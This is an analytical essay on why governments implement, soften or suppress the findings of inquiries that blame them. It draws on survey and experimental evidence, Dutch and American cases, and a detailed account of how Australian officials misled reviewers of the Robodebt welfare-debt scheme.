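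A low rate of implementation after one year does not necessarily mean that a government is resisting criticism of its own services. In 2023 the Yoorrook Justice Commission, an inquiry into injustice against Aboriginal people in the Australian state of Victoria, called for changes to the state's policing, youth detention and child protection. Brennan (2024), in *Minority of Yoorrook Justice Commission's recommendations implemented a year after interim report*, reports that 15 percent of the recommendations had been fully implemented after one year. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission had reached only 22 percent at about the same stage, although it had wide support in both parties and no scandal to investigate.

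### What else could explain the differences

Recommendations in reports that assign blame are probably harder to carry out than most. A report that faults a department is likely to propose an outside watchdog, a new legal right or a transfer of power, while a report that faults nobody may propose better training manuals. A government might refuse the watchdog because it resents the criticism, or because it thinks the watchdog is a bad idea.

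The Parenting Research Centre's review includes two recommendations that governments did not fully carry out. One report on the Australian Capital Territory proposed that a council should oversee child protection services and share the territory's legal responsibility for children in care. The government refused because it did not want to dilute the accountability of its chief executive. In 2005 a national report called for an external body to review complaints about abuse in church institutions. Eight years later the federal government appointed a children's commissioner, but gave the commissioner no power to handle individual complaints. In both cases officials kept more control than the report wanted, but they may have had sound reasons.

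Public servants who answered the Centre's survey and people it interviewed named tight budgets, staff shortages and existing workloads as major obstacles to carrying out recommendations. Governments also said that some recommendations duplicated existing services or had become redundant. These explanations don't rule out embarrassment as a reason, since few governments would cite it.

The number of recommendations may matter too. Excluding the home insulation inquiry, the rates in the Australian study fall from 100 percent for the reports with five and 38 recommendations to 59 percent for the one with 61 and 38 percent for those with 79 and 212. A long list gives a government more chances to do the easy things and quietly drop the rest. It may also mean that the inquiry tackled a bigger problem.

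A change of government is hard to use as a test of whether blaming the sponsor matters, because it can remove both a report's main opponent and its main supporter. The people Stark and colleagues interviewed often attributed abandoned recommendations to the turnover of Australian leaders between 2007 and 2019, because an inquiry tends to be closely tied to the minister who ordered it. The effect was clearest for the inquiries into unions, where a new government might dismantle the previous one's reforms.

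The hardest problem is that researchers can track recommendations only from inquiries that took place. Ministers refuse most calls for inquiries, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan's work on British cases suggests that they consider the likely blame when they decide. The inquiries they eventually grant are unusual. The Institute for Government's *How government inquiries succeed* (2025) points out that Britain's inquiries into the Post Office scandal, infected blood and police violence at Orgreave all followed several failed investigations and long campaigns by victims and families. Such campaigners are likely to keep pressing the government after the report comes out.

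An invented example shows how much this could distort a comparison. Suppose ten scandals implicate serving ministers, who grant inquiries into only two of them because the campaigns are too strong to resist. The campaigners then get 60 percent of the recommendations carried out. Governments would have carried out only 20 percent of the recommendations from inquiries into the other eight. The average across all ten would be 28 percent, but a researcher can observe only the 60 percent. If inquiries that blame outsiders average 50 percent, the researcher will conclude that blaming the government makes it more likely to act.

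The bias could also run the other way. Stark and colleagues raise the possibility that a government forced into an inquiry is less receptive to the report than one that wanted advice. A low implementation rate might then reflect the fight over holding the inquiry more than anything in the report.

### Data that would settle the question

Better data could remove some of these problems. Researchers would need to code each recommendation, instead of each report, by whether it follows from a finding against a serving minister, the sponsor's department, a previous government or an outsider. They could then compare recommendations within the same report, which share a sponsor, a publication date and roughly the same publicity. The coders should not know which recommendations the government carried out. They would also need to rate the cost of each recommendation and record whether it required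 legislation and who had to act on it. Checking the results after two years and again after five would distinguish slow progress from none.

Some of the data needed to test the effect of blame already exist. Tama made his data public in *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (2013), and Stark and colleagues built a database for each of their six inquiries. Researchers could code both sets of data for blame without tracking every recommendation again. The Australian data contain no report aimed mainly at a serving minister, so researchers would have to add inquiries of that kind from elsewhere.

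Recoding also can't account for the inquiries that ministers refused. The best way to address that is probably to look at standing investigators such as audit offices. If, in cases these investigators chose themselves, recommendations that criticise a department are carried out less often than equally difficult ones that don't, blame is the most likely reason.

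## How can a sponsor stop or soften findings before they are published?

Studies that track recommendations start from published reports, so they can't count findings that officials talked investigators out of or reports that were never published. A sponsor who wants to avoid blame can act at several points before publication, which is usually easier than disputing a report once it is public.

Most of the systematic evidence concerns commissioned research, not public inquiries. The main British source is *Evaluation under contract* (LSE GV314 Group and Page, 2014), which reports a survey by students and staff on an undergraduate course at the London School of Economics. In autumn 2011 they searched online for reports of research that the government had commissioned since 2005, and found 215. They sent a questionnaire to 357 academics who had written these reports or whose university web pages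 mentioned similar work. About 205 (57 percent) replied.

Of the 357 names, 251 came from reports that anyone could find online. The survey therefore probably missed many researchers whose reports a department had suppressed.

### Choosing the question

A department can avoid unwelcome findings by not commissioning the research. In the survey, 49 percent of respondents disagreed that government often takes risks in commissioning research that might expose shortcomings, and 31 percent agreed. But departments didn't study only safe subjects. Of the 215 reports, 71 percent covered pilot schemes or policies less than three years old, so departments were mostly evaluating their own recent work. Only 22 percent of the reports suggested improvements without judging whether the policy had succeeded.

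The wording of the questions seems to matter more than the choice of subject. Reports were much less likely to support the policy when the department gave the researchers a broad idea and let them write the precise questions.

| Who wrote the precise questions | Respondents | Reports that supported the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The department | 80 | 50% |
| The department and the researchers together | 44 | 57% |
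| The researchers | 43 | 23% |

Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap this large (p < 0.001), and the LSE GV314 Group found no other form of government influence with a comparable link to the conclusions.

One respondent said the department would not let their team's experiment compare the programme with a realistic control group. Another said officials changed a project's entire sample of case studies, which gave more weight to people who sympathised with the policy. A third said the department had more or less told the team at the outset that the report should show the programme was cost-effective. Researchers who accept terms like these can write a report that is accurate but still favourable, so the sponsor doesn't need to edit it afterwards.

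The survey doesn't prove that departments' writing the questions caused the favourable reports. Departments may write precise questions about schemes they already know are going well, and give researchers more freedom on unsolved problems. The group couldn't check this, because asking respondents which policy they had studied would have identified them.

### Choosing and paying the investigator

An investigator who depends on the sponsor for future work has a reason to please it. In the LSE group's collection, 62 percent of reports by government employees were positive, compared with 58 percent of those by private consultants and 52 percent of those by academics. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the three groups may have studied different kinds of policy.

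The best causal evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the more polluting industrial plants must submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state regulator. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, heard from both plants and auditors that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). A thorough audit would have cost the auditor roughly 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, which suggests that many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

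The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They randomly put about half the plants into a new scheme and left the others under the old one. The new scheme changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Independent technical teams repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' visits without warning.
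- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old scheme, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. The new scheme made such false reports 80 percent less likely. Auditors who worked under both schemes at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

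Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and it fell most at the dirtiest plants. For example, average particle levels in boiler chimneys were above 250 parts per million at plants under the old scheme and below 200 at plants under the new one. The legal limit was 150.

The researchers in this experiment introduced all four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that whoever pays the auditor gets the result they want, although people sometimes cite it as proof. It also didn't test what would happen if a government moved auditors' fees into a central fund but still let the audited body choose its auditor, with nobody checking the work.

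A second part of the project suggests that better information has limited value if no penalty follows. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes preliminary results from sending government inspectors to randomly chosen plants about twice as often as usual. The regulator cited these plants for more violations but did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties, and pollution did not fall significantly.

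In Gujarat, the regulator wanted accurate reports on dye works and could close a plant. But a government that commissions an investigation of itself is in the position of both the regulator and the plant, and may not want an accurate report.

In Italy, mayors used to choose the professional auditors who reviewed their towns' budgets. In 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced this system with a lottery. Towns switched between 2012 and 2015, as their auditors' terms ran out. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares the towns that switched early with those still waiting.

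Before the reform, 31 percent of auditors lived in the town they audited, and 7 percent shared a surname with a local politician. Both figures then fell to about 1 percent or less. Towns with a randomly assigned auditor increased their net budget surpluses by 8 percent and their debt repayments by 9 percent without cutting spending. Their property tax revenue rose by more than 20 percent, mainly because they taxed property that had previously gone untaxed.

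The effects were larger in towns whose last chosen auditor had been in a first term and could still be reappointed. This fits the idea that auditors had been going easy on mayors to keep their jobs. But municipal auditors in Italy also advise towns as they prepare their budgets, so some of the improvement may have come from better advice. Vannutelli also found bigger effects with more expert auditors, which suggests a lottery could do some harm if it replaces someone who understands the town's finances with someone who doesn't.

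The national government could impose the lottery because it had authority over the mayors and would have had to cover their municipalities' debts. Even so, in 2019 the large cities regained the right to choose the heads of their audit committees.

### Editing the draft

Researchers under contract normally show the department a draft, which lets officials correct mistakes and ask for kinder wording. In the LSE survey, departments asked 33 percent of respondents for one or two substantial changes and another 19 percent for more than two. The questionnaire defined a substantial change as one that affected how readers would interpret the findings or how much weight they would give them.

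Of the 89 researchers whose department had asked for changes, 74 percent reached a compromise, 20 percent did what the department wanted and 5 percent changed nothing. One respondent described an official who had insisted on a set of figures because he expected them to make the programme look good. When they didn't, his team emailed and phoned four or five times a day to get them taken out. The figures were eventually removed from the executive summary. Most respondents who gave such accounts said they had changed the wording but not the substance.

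The survey offers little evidence that these requests led to more favourable conclusions. Reports were supportive in 46 percent of cases where the department had asked for no changes, 52 percent where the two sides had compromised, and 15 percent among the 13 researchers who made the changes as asked. None of these differences was statistically significant. The last figure is presumably low because officials ask for the most changes when a draft is critical.

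Classifying reports only as supportive or unsupportive also misses much softening. If officials persuade a researcher to turn a damning report into a mildly critical one, the report still counts as unsupportive.

The LSE group then combined three signs of pressure: the department's involvement in writing the questions, too much contact during the project, and requests for changes to the draft. Of the researchers who reported at most one of these, 42 percent wrote supportive reports, compared with 50 percent of those who reported two or three. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time (p = 0.34). This counts against the idea that pressure in general leads to favourable reports. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a department writing the questions, because a researcher whose department did so and then left the project alone falls into the low-pressure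 group.

Only 4 percent of respondents agreed that ministers will act on social research that contradicts their views, and 71 percent disagreed. These figures reflect what academics believe about ministers, and few of them would have seen a minister make such a decision. Several respondents said that the civil servants who managed research often protected it from colleagues in charge of the policy.

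All these answers are researchers' own accounts of how they behaved. An academic's reputation depends on seeming independent, so respondents had a reason to say they had resisted, whether or not they had.

A Dutch scandal made it possible to partly check such accounts. In December 2017 a current affairs programme reported that senior justice ministry officials had interfered with research into the ministry's policy on soft drugs. The WODC, a centre inside the ministry that is formally independent of it, did the research. According to the programme, WODC researchers had changed unwelcome conclusions and reworded research questions at officials' request. The minister told journalists that a recently updated protocol would prevent this from happening again, and ordered an independent inquiry.

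*Policy research under pressure* presents the evidence from that inquiry, which included interviews, several hundred emails and other documents, and a survey of 673 people. Twenty-nine percent of the WODC's own researchers reported unwanted influence from ministry officials in the previous two years. One member of a committee overseeing a study recalled an official using "track changes" to mark the conclusions he wanted, which the committee refused to accept. A WODC researcher admitted moving findings from the main text into a footnote.

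Sixty-one percent of WODC researchers said they had refused to make any changes, and only 3 percent said they had ever altered results for policy reasons. But about 9 percent of outside researchers and 10 percent of committee members said they had seen WODC researchers do so. Several people can witness the same incident, so the higher figures don't prove that the researchers were hiding anything. They do suggest that surveying only the researchers would undercount such changes.

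The WODC had two safeguards against pressure from officials, but neither stopped it. Its protocol banned officials from giving direct orders, but they seldom needed to give them because they could suggest another look at the conclusions for "methodological reasons", or invite a junior researcher to meet a senior director. Before the scandal, fewer than a quarter of the researchers knew the protocol well. Each study also had a supervisory committee, usually chaired by a professor, but a ministry official sat on it, and officials often commented on reports outside its meetings.

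Ministry officials saw some of this differently. One called suggested changes to the text "a normal type of interaction", and another thought researchers should be able to withstand the pressure. A comment on method can be both correct and politically convenient. The investigators asked researchers which influence had been unwanted, so their evidence shows that pressure was common at the WODC but doesn't establish the motive behind each request.

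The Dutch code of conduct for research lets a sponsor choose the topic and the question but forbids it to interfere with the method or the conclusions. If the British survey is right, the code still allows the form of influence that matters most.

Softening can also look like ordinary drafting when the same agency promotes an industry and oversees its safety. The US Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged nuclear power and licensed reactors. According to a history on the website of the NRC, today's US nuclear regulator, the commission's safety staff drafted rules in 1966 for building reactors near earthquake faults, including an explicit ban on reactors in active earthquake zones. The commission's reactor development division worried that the rules would exclude too many sites. By January 1969, after long discussions with the division, the staff had dropped the ban, although the rest of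 the text still made approval of such a site very unlikely.

### Delaying or refusing publication

A sponsor that can't change a report may still decide when the public sees it. The WODC's protocol gave the ministry six weeks to publish. About 10 percent of WODC researchers said they had seen a report come out late, or not at all, for policy reasons. Even a delay of a few weeks can keep findings out of a parliamentary debate on the policy.

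The ministry could also publish a report on time but misdescribe its findings. One of its press releases announced that a new approach to serious crime had led to less reoffending. The WODC report behind it showed a fall in such crimes, but the researchers had found no correlation with the policy, let alone a causal link. "We have to sell a message," an official said in defense of selective presentation in general.

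Findings can go unpublished in several ways. The consultancy PwC never finished its report on Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme. NIST, the American standards agency, did not publish a report on testing AI systems. The British government released only a shortened account of the inquiry into the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale.

The Atomic Energy Commission published one frightening study of reactor accidents and withheld its successor. In the 1950s, when Congress was considering a law to have the government insure reactor owners against the cost of a disaster, a congressional committee asked the commission how likely a major accident was and how much damage it would do. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which worked under contract to the commission, produced a report in March 1957 that became known as WASH-740.

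The scientists judged a catastrophe extremely unlikely, with a chance of between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor each year. They stressed that this was little more than an educated guess, because nobody had enough experience of running reactors. In the worst case they considered, an accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. The new law would cover only $560 million, including private insurance. Congress passed the law with little debate, and according to the NRC's history, WASH-740 made little difference.

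In 1964 and 1965 the commission had the study revised to account for the larger reactors that companies were designing. The worst case rose to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage. The commission did not publish the revision.

The commission had an obvious reason to keep these figures quiet. The insurance law would not cover reactors licensed after 1 August 1967 unless Congress extended it, and companies considered the insurance indispensable. There was also a respectable argument against publishing, because the calculations assumed terrible weather, no containment building around the reactor and the escape of half its core, and newspapers might well have reported the result as a forecast. However, the commission had already published WASH-740, which relied on similarly extreme assumptions.

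The timing makes self-protection plausible but doesn't prove it. The commission did not always put the industry first. In the same period, earthquake risks raised in its safety reviews helped end plans for two Californian reactors, at Bodega Head and Malibu.

### Dissolving the investigating body

A sponsor can also remove the investigators before they write anything. This leaves no suppressed report to leak, and the government can describe the removal as a reorganisation.

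The Cyber Safety Review Board brought together American officials and private experts to investigate major computer security failures. President Joe Biden's administration set it up as an advisory body within the Department of Homeland Security. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in late 2024 the board began investigating how Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into the networks of nine American telecoms companies.

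On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the acting secretary of the Department of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed every member of its advisory committees, including the cyber review board. In his memo, he gave the reasons as "eliminating the misuse of resources" and making sure the department's work put national security first. People who knew about the decision told Defense One that it was part of a drive to cut costs (*DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against 'misuse of resources'*, 2025). Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) predicted that it would delay the Salt Typhoon investigation.

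Some critics saw the dismissals as a political purge. *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a commentary by someone who had worked with two other DHS committees, calls them "based solely on politics" and predicts that new members would tell Trump what he wanted to hear. The writer presents this as opinion and had no inside knowledge of the decision.

The available evidence does not show that anyone meant to stop the Salt Typhoon investigation. According to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*, the dismissal memo did not name the board and also applied to committees that weren't investigating anything. The intrusions had come to light under Biden, so the findings would probably have embarrassed the telecoms companies and the previous government more than the new one. But an administration that valued the investigation could have exempted the board or let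 it finish. Indifference would explain the dismissals as well as fear of blame does, and either would interrupt the work.

Huffman's memo removed the members without abolishing the board, and they were welcome to reapply, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. Twenty months later, Congress was still working on a response to the intrusions. In September 2026, senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a bill to create a group of government and industry representatives that would write voluntary security standards for telecoms companies (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). This is a different task from the one the board had started, which was to establish how the hackers got in.

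## Why did reviews of Australia's Robodebt scheme fail to stop it?

Australian officials used several of these methods on reviews of Robodebt, the critics' name for an automated system that recovered overpaid welfare benefits. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and recovered more than A$750 million from more than 380,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Many of them did not owe the money. Lawyers, an ombudsman, consultants and a tribunal all examined some part of the scheme before the government abandoned it. The first lawyers to examine it doubted that it was legal before it started.

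### How averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt compared the earnings that recipients had reported to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, with the tax office's records of what employers had paid them over the year. To make the comparison, it divided the year's pay by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, and assumed that the person had earned the same amount in each one.

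Suppose someone earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half.

| Period | Fortnights | Actual pay per fortnight | Pay assumed by Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, no benefits | 13 | A$1,000 | A$500 |
| On benefits, no work | 13 | A$0 | A$500 |

She truthfully reported no income while she was on benefits, but the system counts A$500 a fortnight as unreported income, or A$6,500 in total. If we assume for simplicity that each dollar of pay reduces her benefit by 50 cents, she appears to owe the government A$3,250.

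The department then asked her to prove that she hadn't under-reported her income, and if she couldn't, it demanded the money. The scheme covered benefits going back to 2010–11, so some people needed payslips that were years old. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 percent of people did not respond when the department tried to contact them, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), which outlines the findings of the later public inquiry into the scheme.

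Before Robodebt, officials seldom averaged people's income, and they usually did so when the recipient agreed and other information suggested steady pay. The department had good reason to know that averaging was unreliable without such checks. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff had worked out by hand.

### The 2014 legal advice

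A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and law. In late 2014 its officials asked their in-house lawyers about the Human Services proposal. The lawyers replied that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

Social Services passed this on in January 2015 and told Human Services that the scheme would need a change in the law. Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager in charge of the proposal, sent the objections to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He then removed every mention of averaging and new legislation from the draft brief for the minister.

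After Social Services objected again, some of the warning went back into the brief. The version that the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed on 20 February said that the proposal required legislative change, but only a close reader would have seen that averaging was the reason. The paper that went to a Cabinet committee in March dropped the warning for good. It did not mention averaging and said there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it.

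The proposal was supposed to save about A$1 billion by reviewing 866,857 cases, and the royal commission described intense pressure on officials to find savings. Asking Parliament to change the law would have delayed the scheme and made public how it worked. Nobody needed to pressure the lawyers at this stage, because the decision-makers never saw what the lawyers had written.

### The Ombudsman's investigation

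By the end of 2016 the scheme was drawing heavy public criticism. On 6 January 2017 Barry Jackson, who was temporarily running Human Services, asked for advice on whether averaging was legal, which his department had never obtained. Its lawyers produced several drafts and at first recommended consulting the Australian Government Solicitor, a separate legal service.

Human Services did not consult it that year. On 21 January Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary overseeing the scheme, wrote to colleagues about a possible class action. She thought it might prompt new questions from the minister and perhaps the prime minister, so the department might need advice very quickly. But she wasn't sure she wanted to "scare the horses" by seeking advice outside the department.

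The royal commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, had stopped the request after returning from leave on 10 January. It thought she wanted to keep the scheme's illegality from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies and had just opened an inquiry. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of a later investigation into six people involved in the scheme, disputes this. Work on the advice had continued for several days after Campbell's return, and the investigators found no evidence that she had ordered it to stop. They thought Golightly's reluctance was the most likely explanation.

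The Ombudsman's office, a permanent investigative body, told both departments that it would examine whether the scheme followed the law. That was the right question, but the office relied on the departments to answer it.

On 16 January, Social Services officials, including deputy secretary Serena Wilson, met the Ombudsman's staff and did not mention the 2014 advice. Social Services then asked one of the lawyers behind that advice for a new opinion. This time she argued that averaging could justify a debt as a last resort. The royal commission found that pressure from a colleague had influenced her.

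When the Ombudsman's office asked for legal advice on averaging in February, Social Services held back the 2014 advice. The plan nearly failed because Human Services had separately handed over the brief Morrison had signed, which referred to changing the law. The Ombudsman's office asked again. On 1 March Social Services sent both pieces of advice, along with an incorrect explanation that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to deal with the earlier concerns.

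The Ombudsman's staff therefore had the 2014 advice more than a month before they published their report, and could have asked why the same department's lawyers had changed their minds. Instead, they relied heavily on a letter from the head of Social Services, Finn Pratt, who assured them that the scheme met legislative requirements. Pratt later said he had done nothing to check this. According to the Northern Daily Leader, the royal commission concluded that officials set out to mislead the Ombudsman, but that "deficiencies in the ombudsman's own processes" also weakened the investigation.

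In its April 2017 report, the Ombudsman recommended improvements to the scheme but accepted that it was lawful. Human Services, which had paused the scheme in January, then resumed it.

The Ombudsman's report was probably worse than no investigation, because an agency that misleads an independent investigator can get a more useful endorsement than it could write itself. Both departments cited the report whenever critics questioned the scheme's legality. Michael Keenan, who became human services minister in December 2017, said he had relied on it. In March 2018 the department's chief lawyer, Annette Musolino, defended averaging partly on the ground that the Ombudsman had not found it unlawful.

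### The PwC report

While the Ombudsman was investigating, Human Services commissioned its own review. On 31 January 2017 Campbell phoned Terry Weber, a senior partner at the consultancy PwC, and said she was worried about the scheme's targets and wanted an outside organisation to review how it worked.

The department and PwC signed a contract in mid-February for A$853,859 before tax. PwC would map the department's processes, suggest improvements and deliver a final report after about eight weeks. It would invoice half the fee partway through and the rest at the end.

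PwC's contract did not cover the most important question, which was whether averaging produced accurate debts, though one stage of the work would consider the legal basis for the department's rules. Officials also had PwC remove the word "debt" from its proposal. Shane West, the partner running the project, later said this was because collecting debts fell outside the job.

The department wanted practical help quickly. On 9 March West told Weber that the minister, Alan Tudge, had asked how to limit spending and recover more money. West wrote that Human Services expected to fall well short of its savings target and seemed "desperate to stem the bleeding".

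PwC prepared a slide presentation for Tudge alongside its written report, and Golightly edited the slides in detail. Late on 17 April she asked Weber to state near the start that an online system was still the right approach, if PwC believed this, because the media had questioned it. Weber agreed 13 minutes later. PwC showed the slides to Campbell and Tudge's chief of staff on 19 April. By the end of the month, West was asking Weber how far they were "selling the message of Malisa [Golightly] in particular versus presenting our analysis and views". PwC showed the slides to Tudge on 22 May.

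By 30 May the written report was almost finished, and one draft ran to 106 pages. PwC endorsed the scheme's overall aim but wrote that the department needed to redesign how it ran the scheme and revise its savings forecast. The royal commission described the draft more bluntly, in a passage quoted by Crikey (2023), saying it showed that the scheme would not deliver the planned savings, that many debts were wrong and that the online process had failed.

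PwC never delivered the report. On 5 June a Human Services official asked PwC to invoice for the remaining half of the fee, and the department paid in full. Nobody amended the contract, and neither side has a written record of why the report wasn't delivered. In July 2023, after the royal commission drew attention to the fee, PwC promised to repay all of it.

### Who stopped it, and why?

West testified to the royal commission in February 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, said his evidence "challenges credulity" and suggested that someone might have given PwC a "nod and a wink" to bury the report (InDaily, 2023).

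Holmes concluded in her own report that Campbell had told Weber around 6 June not to finalise the PwC report. Campbell had started the review and attended presentations, and a PwC employee remembered a colleague telling him that Weber had spoken to Campbell. Weber couldn't recall the conversation but accepted that it was possible. Holmes thought the "rational inference" was that Campbell considered the detail damaging to the department's reputation and her own.

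The witnesses gave different explanations. Campbell swore that she had not known PwC was writing a report as well as the slides. West said he never discussed dropping the report with anyone at the department. Thai Bowe, who worked on the draft, understood that officials wanted to get on with fixing the scheme and keep media interest low. Jason McNamara, who managed the project for Human Services, told the anti-corruption investigators that the slides were just as critical as the report. He thought the department had probably been afraid that someone would leak the report.

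The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Golightly had more likely than not made the decision without Campbell. Golightly was responsible for the contract, supervised PwC closely and had tried more than once to shape its results, whereas Campbell had been willing to tell the minister what had gone wrong. The investigators agreed with the royal commission that the aim was to protect the department's reputation. But they thought officials were hiding the criticism from the public, because Tudge had already heard it. His slides were attached to a Cabinet submission, so they were likely to stay secret, but someone might leak a separate report or obtain it under freedom of information law.

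I'd be wrong to treat either account as settled.

The evidence about the motive is stronger than the evidence about who made the decision. Two inquiries examined much the same emails but named different people, and the second gave some weight to Campbell's denial.

Some of the evidence also looks less suspicious on a second reading. The anti-corruption investigators found that PwC staff joked in emails about the "non-report" because Golightly or McNamara had told PwC to title the document an "implementation strategy". The jokes had seemed to show that the staff knew nobody wanted the report. PwC used similar words on its final invoice, though it didn't deliver a document under that name either.

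It seems doubtful that the missing PwC report allowed Robodebt to continue for years, although early coverage suggested it had. McNamara received a paper copy of a draft on 4 May, the minister saw the slides, and PwC had supported the scheme's aim without examining whether averaging was accurate. Publishing the report would still have helped the scheme's critics by putting PwC's criticisms beside the Ombudsman's reassurance.

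### The tribunal and the 2018 outside advice

People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, decided that averaged income was not enough evidence to establish a debt. Human Services did not appeal, so it avoided a higher ruling that might have applied to everyone else, and it continued to average people's incomes.

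Carney made the same argument in a law journal in April 2018. Renée Leon, who had replaced Campbell as head of Human Services, asked Musolino whether the department was confident that the scheme was legal. By Leon's account, Musolino said it was. The royal commission concluded that Musolino had exaggerated the strength of the legal position because she feared exposing her failure to give proper advice in 2017. Musolino told the anti-corruption investigators that she had believed what she said.

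The article also worried people at Social Services. Kristin Lumley, an assistant director, had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017, but her managers refused her request to get outside advice. By May 2018 a more senior official, Allyson Essex, had doubts too. In July, while temporarily in charge of a larger group, Essex gave the instruction to get outside advice.

The law firm Clayton Utz sent its draft advice on 14 August 2018, and Essex discussed it with a colleague soon afterwards. Robodebt continued for another 15 months. Without a rule requiring a decision, an official can leave unwelcome legal advice in draft. The royal commission later recommended that Social Services decide within three months whether to have draft legal advice finalised, and record its reasons if it chose not to.

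### What ended the scheme

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. It later cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and repaid the money it had collected on them.

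This advice raised the same legal problem that Social Services' own lawyers had identified five years earlier, but officials could not easily ask a junior lawyer to contradict the Solicitor-General. They also faced litigation they couldn't control. In its 2023 response to the royal commission, the Australian Government wrote that the Federal Court had found the scheme unlawful. The court approved a A$1.8 billion settlement with the scheme's victims in 2021, according to SBS. It is hard to say whether the advice or the litigation mattered more. Golightly's email suggests they were connected, since the threat of a lawsuit had already made her think in January 2017 that the department might need legal advice.

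The change of government explains the public inquiry better than it explains the end of the scheme, because the Coalition had already stopped using averaging before it lost office. The Coalition did not set up a royal commission. Labor had promised one, and after winning the election in May 2022 it established the commission that August, with a budget of about A$30 million, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

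### What happened to the people involved

In July 2023 Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 to take no action. After complaints from the public, the commission's inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. An independent lawyer then reconsidered the decision. The resulting investigation held private hearings over 35 days and published its findings in March 2026.

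| Person | What the royal commission concluded or alleged | Anti-corruption finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, Human Services manager | Helped write a Cabinet paper that he knew was misleading | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Serena Wilson, Social Services deputy secretary | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert, Social Services manager | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
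| Annette Musolino, Human Services chief lawyer | Gave dishonest legal advice | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Was involved in misleading Cabinet, and stopped both the legal advice and the PwC report | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, social services minister | Allowed Cabinet to be misled | No corrupt conduct |

The investigation found that Withnell had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the two departments were preparing the Cabinet paper. Neither he nor Wilson will be prosecuted as a result, because key admissions they made to the investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

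In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the NACC's result as clearing him of misleading Cabinet. The investigators were deciding only whether six people had acted corruptly, not whether they had run the scheme competently or asked the questions they should have.

### What changed after the royal commission

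In its November 2023 response to the royal commission, the Labor government accepted 49 recommendations in full and seven in principle, according to The Canberra Times. Less than a year later, the Australian Government's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms* counted 28 as fully implemented. HR Career reported the minister's claim that Services Australia, as Human Services is now called, had completed 25 of its 26 recommendations.

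These are the government's own figures, but they have some outside support. The National Anti-Corruption Commission made no recommendations in 2026 because it considered that the government had already carried out the royal commission's proposals on budget papers and on how agencies deal with the Ombudsman, the two points at which the 2014 legal advice had gone missing.

The government implemented half of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations in under a year, which is a good result compared with the home insulation inquiry's 24 percent. Robodebt had far more victims, and Commissioner Catherine Holmes gave the government a numbered list of recommendations that was harder to rewrite.

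Other proposals made less progress. In July 2025 the Australian Greens' *Greens urge end to Robodebt, two years on from Royal Commission* (2025) complained that the government had still not restored a time limit on recovering old debts, which Holmes wanted set at six years. The Greens are Labor's political rivals, but welfare organisations were also calling on the government to carry out the remaining recommendations. In March 2026 *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, by the independent MP Chaney (2026), still called for stronger rules on automated decisions in government.

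The government rejected one proposal outright, Holmes's call to repeal the section of the freedom of information law that protects Cabinet documents. Ministers would then have needed a specific public-interest reason to keep each document secret. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists this among its 57 recommendations, while the government counts 56 and treats it as a closing observation. If the anti-corruption investigators are right about PwC, this secrecy is why officials were content with the slides and didn't want the report. The repeal would also have exposed Labor's ministers, and those of every later government, to more scrutiny.

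## What became of finished hazard reports that blamed governments?

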